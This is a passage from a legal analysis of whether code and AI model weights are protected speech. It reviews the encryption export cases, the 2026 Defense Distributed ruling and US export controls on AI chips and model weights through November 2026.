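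Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but said most people who receive encryption code want to protect their messages and cannot read the code. He thought exporting it was more like handing over a tool than handing out leaflets. The rules seemed to him to be aimed at the tool, because they covered both hardware and software but not printed articles. He would have sent the case back so that Bernstein could argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to his own academic work. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the second vote for Bernstein, acknowledged that Nelson's view had merit and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

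### Why the ruling binds nobody

The Supreme Court never ruled on the encryption export cases. On 30 September 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), Chief Judge Procter Hug announced that a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges had voted to have a larger panel rehear the case. His order also withdrew Judge Fletcher's earlier opinion, which is therefore not a precedent, even for trial courts in the Ninth Circuit.

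The larger panel never heard the case. On 14 January 2000, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code without waiting for permission, as long as they sent the government its location or a copy. The case went back to Patel, and Bernstein challenged what was left of the rules.

At a hearing in October 2002, the government said it would not enforce several parts of the encryption export rules, according to a Bernstein press release reproduced by McCullagh (2002) in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. Judge Patel dismissed the lawsuit a year later, after such assurances, as McCullagh (2003) reported for CNET. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, described the case as over "for now".

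*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a law blog post, accuses the government of loosening its rules whenever a court looked ready to strike them down. The dates fit this account. The State Department lost authority over encryption exports while Patel was considering its rules, and Commerce relaxed its own rules while the Ninth Circuit was preparing to rehear the case. But software companies had also lobbied for years to be allowed to sell encryption abroad, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason.

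Many descriptions of the case leave out the withdrawal of the appellate opinion. Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a summary from Columbia University, reports Fletcher's holding without mentioning it. In 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported Bernstein's challenge, cited the case when it criticised that June's letter to Anthropic, writing that the 1990s litigation helped establish the principle that "code is speech". The word "helped" makes this claim defensible, but it would be wrong to say that *Bernstein* settled the matter. Only the trial judge's reasoning and the withdrawn appellate opinion remain, and other judges may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them.

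### Three other cases about code

In February 1994, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption methods. The department replied that he could export the book freely. He then asked about a floppy disk with the same code on it, and the department classified the disk as a defense article.

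Karn sued, and lost in March 1996, less than a month before Patel's first ruling went the other way. Judge Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the code. He found the rule content-neutral because the government objected to what foreigners could do with the disk, not to any idea on it. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. Karn argued that the rule achieved nothing because the code was already available abroad. Richey saw this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which a court should not second-guess. Karn also conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort than using it from the disk.

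The rules changed during Karn's appeal, and the appeals court sent the case back to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in 1997, according to the government's later brief there. No appeals court ever decided his First Amendment claim.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs that he used in a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export his textbook but demanded a licence for the software. Judge James Gwin rejected his lawsuit in July 1998. Gwin wrote that encryption software was "indistinguishable from dedicated computer hardware that does encryption", a passage that Nelson quoted in his *Bernstein* dissent. Karn's lawyers had to tell the court in his case that Gwin had expressly disagreed with Patel (Venable, 1998).

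The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed the district court in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It also held that intermediate scrutiny applies because the code has a function as well as a message. Under that standard, the government would have to show that the harm it feared was real and that the rule would reduce it. The court did not decide whether the government could show this. New encryption export rules had come out in January 2000, so the court sent the case back for reconsideration under them.

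*Junger* is thus a better authority than *Bernstein* for the claim that source code is speech, since it was never withdrawn. But the Third Circuit rejected its approach in 2026, so the question is not settled. A company that relies on *Junger* also gets a much weaker test than *Bernstein*'s admirers envision.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the government's side won outright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans distributing tools for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Eight film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny because the statute targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The court upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking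 to it.

| Case | Measure under attack | Test | Result | Force today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (trial court, 1996) | State Department export licence for a disk | Intermediate scrutiny | Government won | Returned in 1997 after the rules changed |
| *Bernstein* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Commerce Department export licence for source code | *Freedman* safeguards; level of scrutiny left open | Bernstein won 2–1 | Withdrawn in 1999; case dismissed in 2003 |
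| *Junger* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Commerce Department export licence for source code | Intermediate scrutiny | Source code protected; fate of the licence left open | Binding in the Sixth Circuit |
| *Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | Domestic ban on distributing unlocking tools | Intermediate scrutiny | Studios won | Binding in the Second Circuit |

Which precedent applies to a current state AI law depends on the state's federal circuit. New York is in the Second Circuit, so a federal judge there who hears a challenge to a rule about releasing a model has to start from *Corley*. California is in the Ninth Circuit, where *Bernstein* would have been binding if the court had not withdrawn the opinion. Neither case offers much guidance on a duty to publish a safety report, because neither concerned compelled speech.

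### Did any court compare export controls with domestic rules?

None of the encryption export cases decided whether export controls are a less restrictive alternative to domestic regulation. In *Bernstein*, *Karn* and *Junger*, the government was defending an export control against plaintiffs who wanted to publish without a licence, so the plaintiffs had no reason to propose domestic regulation of encryption instead. In *Karn*, Judge Richey noted that the plaintiff had not argued that the export rule was substantially broader than necessary. Judge Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein* did not reach the question of milder measures, and in *Junger* the Sixth Circuit named the intermediate scrutiny test but did not apply it.

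*Corley* came closest to a comparison of this kind. The Second Circuit acknowledged that Congress could have punished people who broke into copyrighted works instead of banning distribution of the decryption program. It still upheld the ban, because a content-neutral law does not have to use the least restrictive means. It added that Corley had suggested no less restrictive way to stop the program's instant, worldwide spread. Both options were domestic rules, so the case does not show how a court would treat an export control as the alternative.

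The reasoning in *Corley* would still be a problem for an AI developer. If a court applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on releasing dangerous models, the government could cite *Corley* to argue that it may restrict distribution even though it could punish misuse instead. The developer would respond with *McCullen*, which came 13 years later and required the government to seriously consider less restrictive tools. But the Supreme Court faulted Massachusetts for neglecting tools that addressed the same crowds at the same clinic doors. An export control on AI does not address a release to users within the United States unless it treats posting on the internet as an export, as the 1996 encryption rules did.

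*Karn* is also a problem for a developer who offers export controls as the less restrictive alternative. Richey refused to judge whether an export control was worth having, because he thought that decision belonged to the President. The developer would be asking a judge to find that export controls prevent catastrophes about as well as a domestic safety duty does. If the existing controls were too weak, the developer could propose stricter ones, as *Playboy* seems to allow, but the judge would then have to assess an export policy that no President had adopted. A judge who shares Richey's view of foreign policy would be reluctant to do that.

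## Are model weights speech?

The encryption cases were about source code, which people write and other people read. Training produces model weights automatically, and nobody can read them, so those cases don't settle whether a rule against sharing weights restricts speech. Legal scholars disagree. The closest recent ruling is a 2026 decision on computer files for 3D-printed guns.

### What a person can read

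An AI system contains several different things, though people often call all of them "code". Programmers write source code to train a model and to run it. Paradis describes what happens when someone runs a language model. One program turns the user's words into lists of numbers. Another combines these with the weights in a long series of simple calculations to produce a set of likely next words. A third picks among them and turns the result back into text. The weights usually stay the same throughout.

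| Item | What it is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Instructions that programmers write, often in the language Python | Anyone who knows the language |
| Compiled code, or object code | The same instructions translated into ones and zeros for a processor | Very few people, and only with effort |
| Weights | Billions of numbers that training produces | Nobody directly; researchers study them by running the model or analysing it with other software |
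| Outputs | The text or images the model produces | Anyone |
| Hosted access | A connection to a model on the developer's servers | Users read the outputs but never receive the weights |

A law can restrict one of these items and leave the others alone. If the government bans publication of a model's weights, the developer can still publish the source code and a research paper, and customers can still use a hosted version. If it bans the hosted version, customers lose the outputs.

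### The case against protecting weights

The best-known argument against First Amendment protection for model weights began as a defence of export controls. In early 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, asked for public comments on open-weight models. A group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, citing the encryption cases. Rozenshtein (2024) replied in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that those cases do not extend to weights.

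He argues that code counts as speech only when people use it much as they use ordinary language or mathematical notation, so that its expressive role outweighs its practical one. In his view, weights fail this test because their main use is to make a computer run a model, and because people cannot communicate through billions of unexplained numbers.

Rozenshtein relies for his first premise on the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised *Junger* for protecting source code on the ground that it conveys ideas about programming. Kerr pointed out that the best way to teach someone how a padlock works is to hand over a padlock. If that made the padlock speech, every object would be speech about itself, and the First Amendment would cover all conduct. This is a good reply to the slogan that code is speech, but it doesn't show how a judge should weigh an object that both informs people and does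 something. Rozenshtein admits that there is no clear dividing line, though he thinks weights are far from it.

To support the second premise, he compares a toy model's source code with its weights. A beginner in Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot get any meaning from the weights. In a later article that Paradis quotes, Rozenshtein and two other legal scholars, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, add that no human writes the weights. They note that leading experts needed months to begin to understand how one medium-sized model works.

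People cannot read the raw numbers in a model's weights, but they can learn from things they cannot read directly. Geologists routinely share seismograph output, which is just as opaque. Rozenshtein anticipates this objection and allows that the First Amendment may protect scientific data, but he replies that people mostly use weights to run models, not to describe the world. This is true of most people who download a model, though not of a researcher who wants the weights to study how the model works.

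Mark and Scher also think weights are unprotected. They compare a language model to a skyscraper, whose plans have an expressive part (the architecture) and a functional part (the lift shafts and foundations). They class the weights as functional and the training algorithms as expressive, since engineers write the algorithms as text and discuss them with each other. They also mention the objection that a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional and expressive parts may be inseparable.

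Both papers rely on the similarity between weights and object code, but they overstate how firmly courts have refused to protect object code. Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it in *Bernstein*, but that court expressed no opinion because it had no evidence about how people use object code. Rozenshtein writes that later courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression. Yet in *Corley* the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment protects both source code and object code when one programmer communicates with another. The comparison is therefore less useful to a government in New York than the papers suggest.

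Rozenshtein makes two exceptions. First, someone might distribute weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under a test like intermediate scrutiny. Second, people may have a right to use a model, just as the government could not ban a video game simply because its object code is not speech. He thinks this right rarely protects the weights themselves, because most people use models such as ChatGPT and Claude over the internet.

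### The case for protecting weights

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's principle that "code is speech" would presumably cover weights, but it is too broad because it would also cover computer viruses.

Paradis has a better argument because it does not depend on weights being code at all. He treats them as data and reasons as follows:

1. The material that goes into a language model is itself speech.
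2. The developer exercises editorial judgment in selecting that material and deciding how much each part should count.
3. Encoding speech as numbers does not remove its protection.

He therefore demands strict scrutiny, even of laws about a model's size. He limits the argument to language models. For a model trained on protein structures or moves in the board game Go, he assumes only the protection that scientific data has.

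The first premise is mostly right. The second relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court indicated that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgment when they select and arrange their users' posts. Paradis adds that choosing training data takes thought. But a social media user sees the posts that the company has selected, while a person who downloads weights never sees the training data. A ban on releasing weights restricts what the developer does with the result of training, but the developer can still choose any training data and publish the collection, if copyright law allows.

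On the third premise, Paradis points out that nobody can read the etched surface of a CD or the numbers behind a digital photograph without a machine either, yet both are speech. The usual reply is that a CD player recovers the song the musician recorded, whereas a model writes new text in response to each prompt and can argue for either side of a question. Paradis concedes this difference but finds nothing in current doctrine that makes it matter, since courts protect instrumental music even though it has no literal meaning.

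He also argues that weights carry a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. The Chinese government reviews training data and test answers for this reason. These examples show that a government could suppress ideas by regulating models, and a court should apply strict scrutiny to an American law that did so. They give less support to a challenge to a rule about models that can help design a pathogen. Even if weights are speech, courts normally apply only intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law, and a rule based on the computing power used in training has a good claim to be content-neutral. Paradis therefore needs a further argument that strict scrutiny applies to every law about model size. His best candidate is the editorial-judgment cases, but relying on them brings back the weakness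 in his second premise.

Paradis gives model weights more protection than algorithms because he asks what the weights contain. Mark and Scher reach the opposite ranking because they ask what people can read and discuss. The encryption cases fit Mark and Scher's approach better, since judges in those cases protected source code as a means of communication among programmers.

### The gun-printing files

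The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, decided *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on 12 February 2026. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision, and its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reprints the full opinion.

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for making guns and gun parts on a 3D printer. Some of the files are for designing and editing digital models, and others are ready to print. In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient has a manufacturer's licence. The company and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, argued that the law restricted their speech.

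They had claimed in the trial court that the First Amendment protects all computer code. Judge Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, rejected this. She distinguished between coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies at all, and protection, which is whether it defeats the law. She accepted that it covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Anyone invoking the First Amendment has to show that the law burdens a use of code that communicates ideas.

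This meant rejecting *Junger*, in which the Sixth Circuit had compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Krause replied that a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine do something without conveying an idea to anyone. She borrowed another of Kerr's examples, that robbing a bank is an effective way to teach bank robbery, and noted that a law against spreading ransomware does not automatically violate the rights of the ransomware's author.

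The plaintiffs also argued that their files were "information" and that the Supreme Court protects information. Krause answered with a line of cases about aeronautical charts. These charts are full of information, but courts have treated them as products, like compasses, because pilots rely on them as tools, while the same courts treat a book about mushrooms as expression.

She listed five factors for deciding whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code:

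- its technical nature, for example whether it is source code or object code;
- how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating with whom, and whether either side is a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

She did not explain how much each factor counts or apply the factors to the gun files. The plaintiffs had listed file formats without explaining which files the law restricted, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. They did allege that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but courts disregard such general claims unless specific facts support them. The plaintiffs had declined the trial court's invitation to add detail, so they lost before any evidence came in. The Third Circuit never decided whether the gun files are speech.

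Two weeks later, a federal trial court in Florida used the same five factors in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu*. According to Defense Distributed, that court called the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive" and refused temporary relief because the plaintiff had not supplied enough facts to apply the factors. Defense Distributed has an interest in making the new test look influential, and one trial court's refusal of temporary relief is limited evidence that it is. Both plaintiffs lost because their pleadings contained too few facts. An AI company could avoid that by describing in detail how people use its weights.

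### The petition to the Supreme Court

In its petition, filed on 10 August 2026, Defense Distributed argues that the Third Circuit considered the function of code too early. Threats and incitement also have practical effects, but courts first treat them as speech and then ask whether the government may punish them. The company wants the same order for code, as in *Junger*, where the code's function affected only how strictly the court would review the law. It adds that under the five factors a plaintiff has to give something like expert testimony in the complaint just to have its First Amendment claim considered.

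The company also points out that in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington said the other appeals courts all agree that writing and communicating code is speech. This helps the company, but the government had conceded in that case that the First Amendment applied, so the court did not have to decide the question.

New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition, according to the Supreme Court's docket for case No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The Court asked for a response anyway on 24 September, and the state filed its brief opposing the petition on 25 November. As of 2 December 2026, the Court had not decided whether to take the case. The request for a response is weak evidence that it will, because a single justice can prompt one, as Edwards (2026) notes in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech'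 Case*.

The justices could also take the case without ruling on the code question. Two appeals courts have disagreed over whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey, and the petition also raises that dispute. If the Court took up the code question and sided with the company, the lower courts would still have to choose a level of scrutiny and decide whether New Jersey's law survives it. For now, the Third Circuit's test does not bind federal courts in the three states with AI safety laws.

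### Applying the five factors to weights

Suppose a company posts the weights of a large language model online for anyone to download, and a court applies the Third Circuit's test.

The technical nature of the weights probably counts against the company. They are neither source code nor object code, and Krause acknowledged that gun-design files might not fit those categories either, so a judge would have to reason by analogy. Object code is the closer match because nobody can read the weights. The company would reply that weights do nothing until someone loads them into a program. Defense Distributed made much the same argument about its files, which it called "mere information stores", but the argument failed for lack of supporting facts.

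The way people use the weights also favours the government in most cases. A typical user loads them into a program, types a question and reads an answer that the company never wrote or saw. Any message from the company goes first to a machine. The company can respond that users of a language model read and think about the answers. In an earlier case, which Defense Distributed cites, the Second Circuit denied protection to software meant to make its users act without exercising their own judgment, and chatbots are usually not meant to do that.

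Purpose is the factor that most favors the company. A printer file exists to produce a gun, and encryption software exists to scramble a message. A language model exists to produce language, so even its function involves expression. A judge might find this persuasive, or might think it shows only that the outputs are speech, just as a printing press is a machine even though it prints newspapers. On the last factor, a company could more easily explain what its weights express if it had trained the model on a deliberately chosen set of political texts than if it had used a large part of the internet.

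A court using this test would probably treat an ordinary release of a large model as functional, though the purpose factor makes this far from certain. The result could vary by publisher because the test depends on the particular use that the law burdens. A university group that publishes a small model with a paper so that other scientists can check its findings has a much stronger claim. A company that copies secret weights to its own data centre abroad has almost none, since it is not communicating with anybody. An export control that covered all three cases could be valid against the companies but still open to challenge by the university.

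### The dilemma

Whether model weights count as speech affects both export controls and domestic safety mandates, which is a problem for anyone who wants to argue that export controls are a less restrictive alternative to the mandates.

| If weights are | Export licence for weights | Domestic ban on releasing weights | Domestic duty to publish a safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not speech | Burdens little speech | Rational-basis review, so milder measures are irrelevant | Still compels the company to speak |
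| Both speech and function, as in *Junger* and *Corley* | Intermediate scrutiny likely | Intermediate scrutiny likely | Still compels the company to speak |
| Pure speech, as Paradis argues | Suspect as a prior restraint | Strict scrutiny likely | Still compels the company to speak |

If a company challenging a domestic ban on releasing weights concedes that weights are not speech, an export licence seems to raise no free-speech problem, but neither does the ban, so the court never considers less restrictive alternatives. The same is true of a law about how companies store weights or guard them against theft. If the company argues that weights are speech, it gets the strict test it wants, but it must then propose export licensing, under which officials decide who may receive that speech, as the less restrictive alternative.

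The company could answer that a licence is still milder because it restricts only foreign recipients. That argument holds for weights that a company sends privately to particular customers, but not for open-weight models, because anything on a public website can reach people abroad. If the export rules treated posting as an export, as the encryption rules did in 1996, an American who wanted to publish weights for other Americans would need a licence too.

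The middle position does not help the company much, because under intermediate scrutiny the government would not have to choose the least restrictive means.

The dilemma disappears when the company is challenging a duty to publish a safety report. The company writes the report in ordinary English, so the duty compels speech whether or not weights are speech. The company can consistently argue that its report is speech and its weights are not, and that the government should therefore regulate the weights. Since the three state laws consist mostly of disclosure duties, this is the most coherent version of the argument against them. But the company would be on record saying that the First Amendment doesn't stop a legislature from banning the release of weights. That might not matter to a developer that keeps its weights secret, but a developer that publishes them would be giving up its main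 constitutional defence against such a ban.

A company challenging an approval law that covers hosted models could also avoid the dilemma by conceding that weights are not speech, arguing that the law restricts outputs, and proposing a control on exporting weights that does not restrict American users. Such an approval law can keep Americans from using a model at all, which affects outputs as well as weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects outputs as the speech of the person who uses the model as a tool. They also discuss the rights of listeners, whom the Supreme Court has protected even when the speaker was a foreign propagandist. Rozenshtein also leaves open a right to use models. The company's argument requires an export control limited to weights, but the June 2026 letter to Anthropic also covered access to hosted models, including access by foreign nationals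 inside the United States.

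## What do US export controls on AI chips and weights cover?

No general export control on model weights is in force. BIS adopted one in January 2025, never enforced it, and deleted it in November 2026. Most of the remaining AI controls cover chips, and a new rule restricts how much computing power foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies.

### How the regulations work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology in the United States, American-made items anywhere, and some foreign-made items. The foreign-made items matter for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the EAR cover chips that foreign factories make with certain American technology. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), such a chip remains subject to the EAR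 after someone builds it into a foreign server.

An exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code. Advanced AI chips are in 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods, and computers that contain them are in 4A090. The letter D stands for software and E for technology. BIS listed model weights as technology, under 4E091, although the same rule described AI models as software programs.

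The exporter then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important one for AI is D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The number and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Officials may review applications under a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case by case.

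Finally, the exporter has to consider who will use the item and for what. For example, an American company needs a licence to ship H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to a company in Beijing or to that company's subsidiary in Paris. It doesn't need one to ship them to a French company in Paris for that company's own research.

An item without its own entry on the list usually needs no licence for export to most countries. Exceptions include exports to embargoed countries, weapons programmes, and foreign companies on BIS's Entity List.

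### The exclusion for published material

Section 734.7 of the EAR treats unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Making it available through libraries, open conferences or public websites qualifies. Published material is generally not subject to the EAR, whatever its topic, destination or likely use.

The regulations have special rules for two kinds of published code. Published encryption software falls outside the EAR only if it meets certain conditions, and files that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer stay under the EAR even after someone posts them online. Most of the lawsuits over whether code is speech have involved these two kinds of code.

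There is no such provision for model weights. On the usual reading, a company that posts weights for anyone to download needs no export licence, even if a Chinese military laboratory downloads them. Sending the same weights privately to a single customer abroad is an export. Some open-weight models come with terms that limit redistribution, so a lawyer could dispute whether they count as published.

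BIS could try to write a special provision for weights too, but that would invite the same lawsuits.

### Chips, from the 2022 ban to the H200

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022. It said it aimed to stop certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from using AI for weapons design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. It did not mention amateurs building biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

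The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers a version of its chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and extended the controls to more countries. It also required licences for chips going to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were to be delivered. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put these changes into effect on 17 November 2023.

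Since then BIS has measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8), more than three times the main threshold of 4,800 in entry 3A090.

In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports.

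The US then relaxed its policy towards China in one respect. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the H200, a newer Nvidia chip with the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out the new licensing policy on 13 January, and the policy took effect two days later. Exporters still need a licence to send the H200, AMD's MI325X or similar chips to China, but officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

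The exporter must meet several conditions. According to Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips, and no company based in an arms-embargoed country may control the laboratory. The exporter may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers for use in the United States. Under the Federal Register text (2026), the exports also may not divert factory capacity from chips for American users, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

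Some of these conditions protect American buyers' chip supply and do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The government also raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range at about the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). A court considering chip controls as a substitute for a safety law would find trade policy mixed with national security.

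### The diffusion rule

The diffusion rule came closest to making export controls a general policy on dangerous AI. BIS released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and published it in the Federal Register two days later. It took effect immediately, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave reasons that overlap with those behind the state safety laws. It warned that AI models could support powerful cyberattacks, and that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts instructions and troubleshooting help for making weapons. It also quoted a presidential memorandum saying that harm could occur "without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections.

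BIS then argued that every export of a leading model, or of the chips to train one, raised the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was in an allied country with good controls of its own. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips. But BIS also wanted foreign companies to benefit from AI and American developers to build data centres abroad. It therefore required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but made exceptions.

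The exceptions depended on which of three tiers a country was in.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close partners, including the UK, Japan and Germany | Few restrictions |
| 2 | More than 100 others, including India, Israel and Singapore | Cap of 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, plus separate allowances for small orders and approved data centres |
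| 3 | Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | Very strict limits |

The Tier 2 cap was about 50,000 H100s per country. Small orders did not count towards it. A buyer who provided a certification could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. According to JD Supra, BIS also wanted notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 chips.

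Larger projects could go through an approval programme for data centres. Companies based in the US or a Tier 1 country could apply for a single approval to build in many countries, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. Other companies could apply country by country, with a separate cap for each country.

To get approval, a company needed a credible plan for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, or a record of meeting the standards. It also could not have ties to the military and intelligence users that the EAR restrict. These conditions appear in the copy of the regulations republished on the site CustomsMobile. Like California's SB 53, they addressed the theft of chips and weights, but they applied to data centres abroad, so an American developer that kept its weights in Virginia did not have to meet them.

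BIS had said the rule would address only the starkest risks and leave most AI technology alone. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), called this "simply incorrect" because the rule required licences for mainstream data-centre and consumer products, regardless of their use. SIA's members stood to lose sales, but the licence requirement did apply worldwide. Even so, a rule that is very costly for chipmakers can count as the less restrictive alternative if it burdens little speech.

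### Entry 4E091 and open-weight models

Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, almost exactly the threshold that the three state laws use to define a frontier model. A developer needed a licence to send these weights to any foreign country unless an exception applied. BIS would consider the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security.

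BIS said it controlled the weights and not the rest of the system because a model's design and the code around it are often public, or easier to reconstruct than new weights are to train. Someone who steals the weights therefore gets most of what the developer paid for.

The entry had a companion rule for models trained outside the United States. If a French company had trained a closed model of this size in Paris on chips covered by the EAR, its weights could have fallen under American export law too.

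The diffusion rule did not control published model weights, however much computing power was used to train the model. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes 4E091 as a control on certain advanced closed-weight models. BIS judged at the time that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks, and it noted that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones.

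A developer therefore had to consider export law before storing its weights on its own server in Brazil, but not before publishing them to everyone in the world. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft and keep a lead over China without interfering with publication, but it is a problem for anyone who offers 4E091 as an alternative to a safety law. The entry burdened little speech mainly because it did not restrict publication, so it did nothing to stop a developer from deliberately releasing a dangerous model.

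### From non-enforcement to repeal

Developers never had to comply with 4E091. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it planned to rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) dates the announcement to 12 May.

The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The rule had also annoyed many Tier 2 countries. Neither complaint was specifically about the control on model weights, and BIS did not announce that it considered weights harmless.

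The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months after the announcement, although many headlines called the announcement a rescission. The earlier chip controls also remained in force, which some exporters seem to have missed. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance reminding exporters that they still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) notes that this requirement dates from November 2023.

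BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule with an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It released the text on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can still change it. The new rule removed the country tiers, the approval programme for data centres, entry 4E091 and its companion rule for weights trained abroad. It contains no replacement control on weights.

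### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips in the mid-2020s, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* states that the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

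Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence when all of the following are true:

- It is sending advanced AI chips, servers containing them, or related software and technology to a data centre abroad.
- The data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to or for companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Subsidiaries count too.
- The supplier knows this. If the data centre refuses to say enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows.

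The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain one. Computing power that serves only commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, is exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

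An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold of 12,000,000 equals about 758 chips. TechCrunch put it at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between two sites that work as one.

This is a small number of chips by the standards of frontier AI. At their peak 8-bit speed, 758 H100s would need just over two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and at a more realistic 40% of peak they would need more than five. A Chinese company that stays under the threshold at one data centre is therefore unlikely to train a model using that much computation there. The rule also applies to companies that want to run existing models for many users, which takes far less computing power than training a new one.

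WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low because the diffusion rule's licence exemption for small orders allowed more than twice as much. The comparison is of limited use because that exemption applied to chips shipped to buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries, while the new threshold applies to computing power that reaches companies from those countries.

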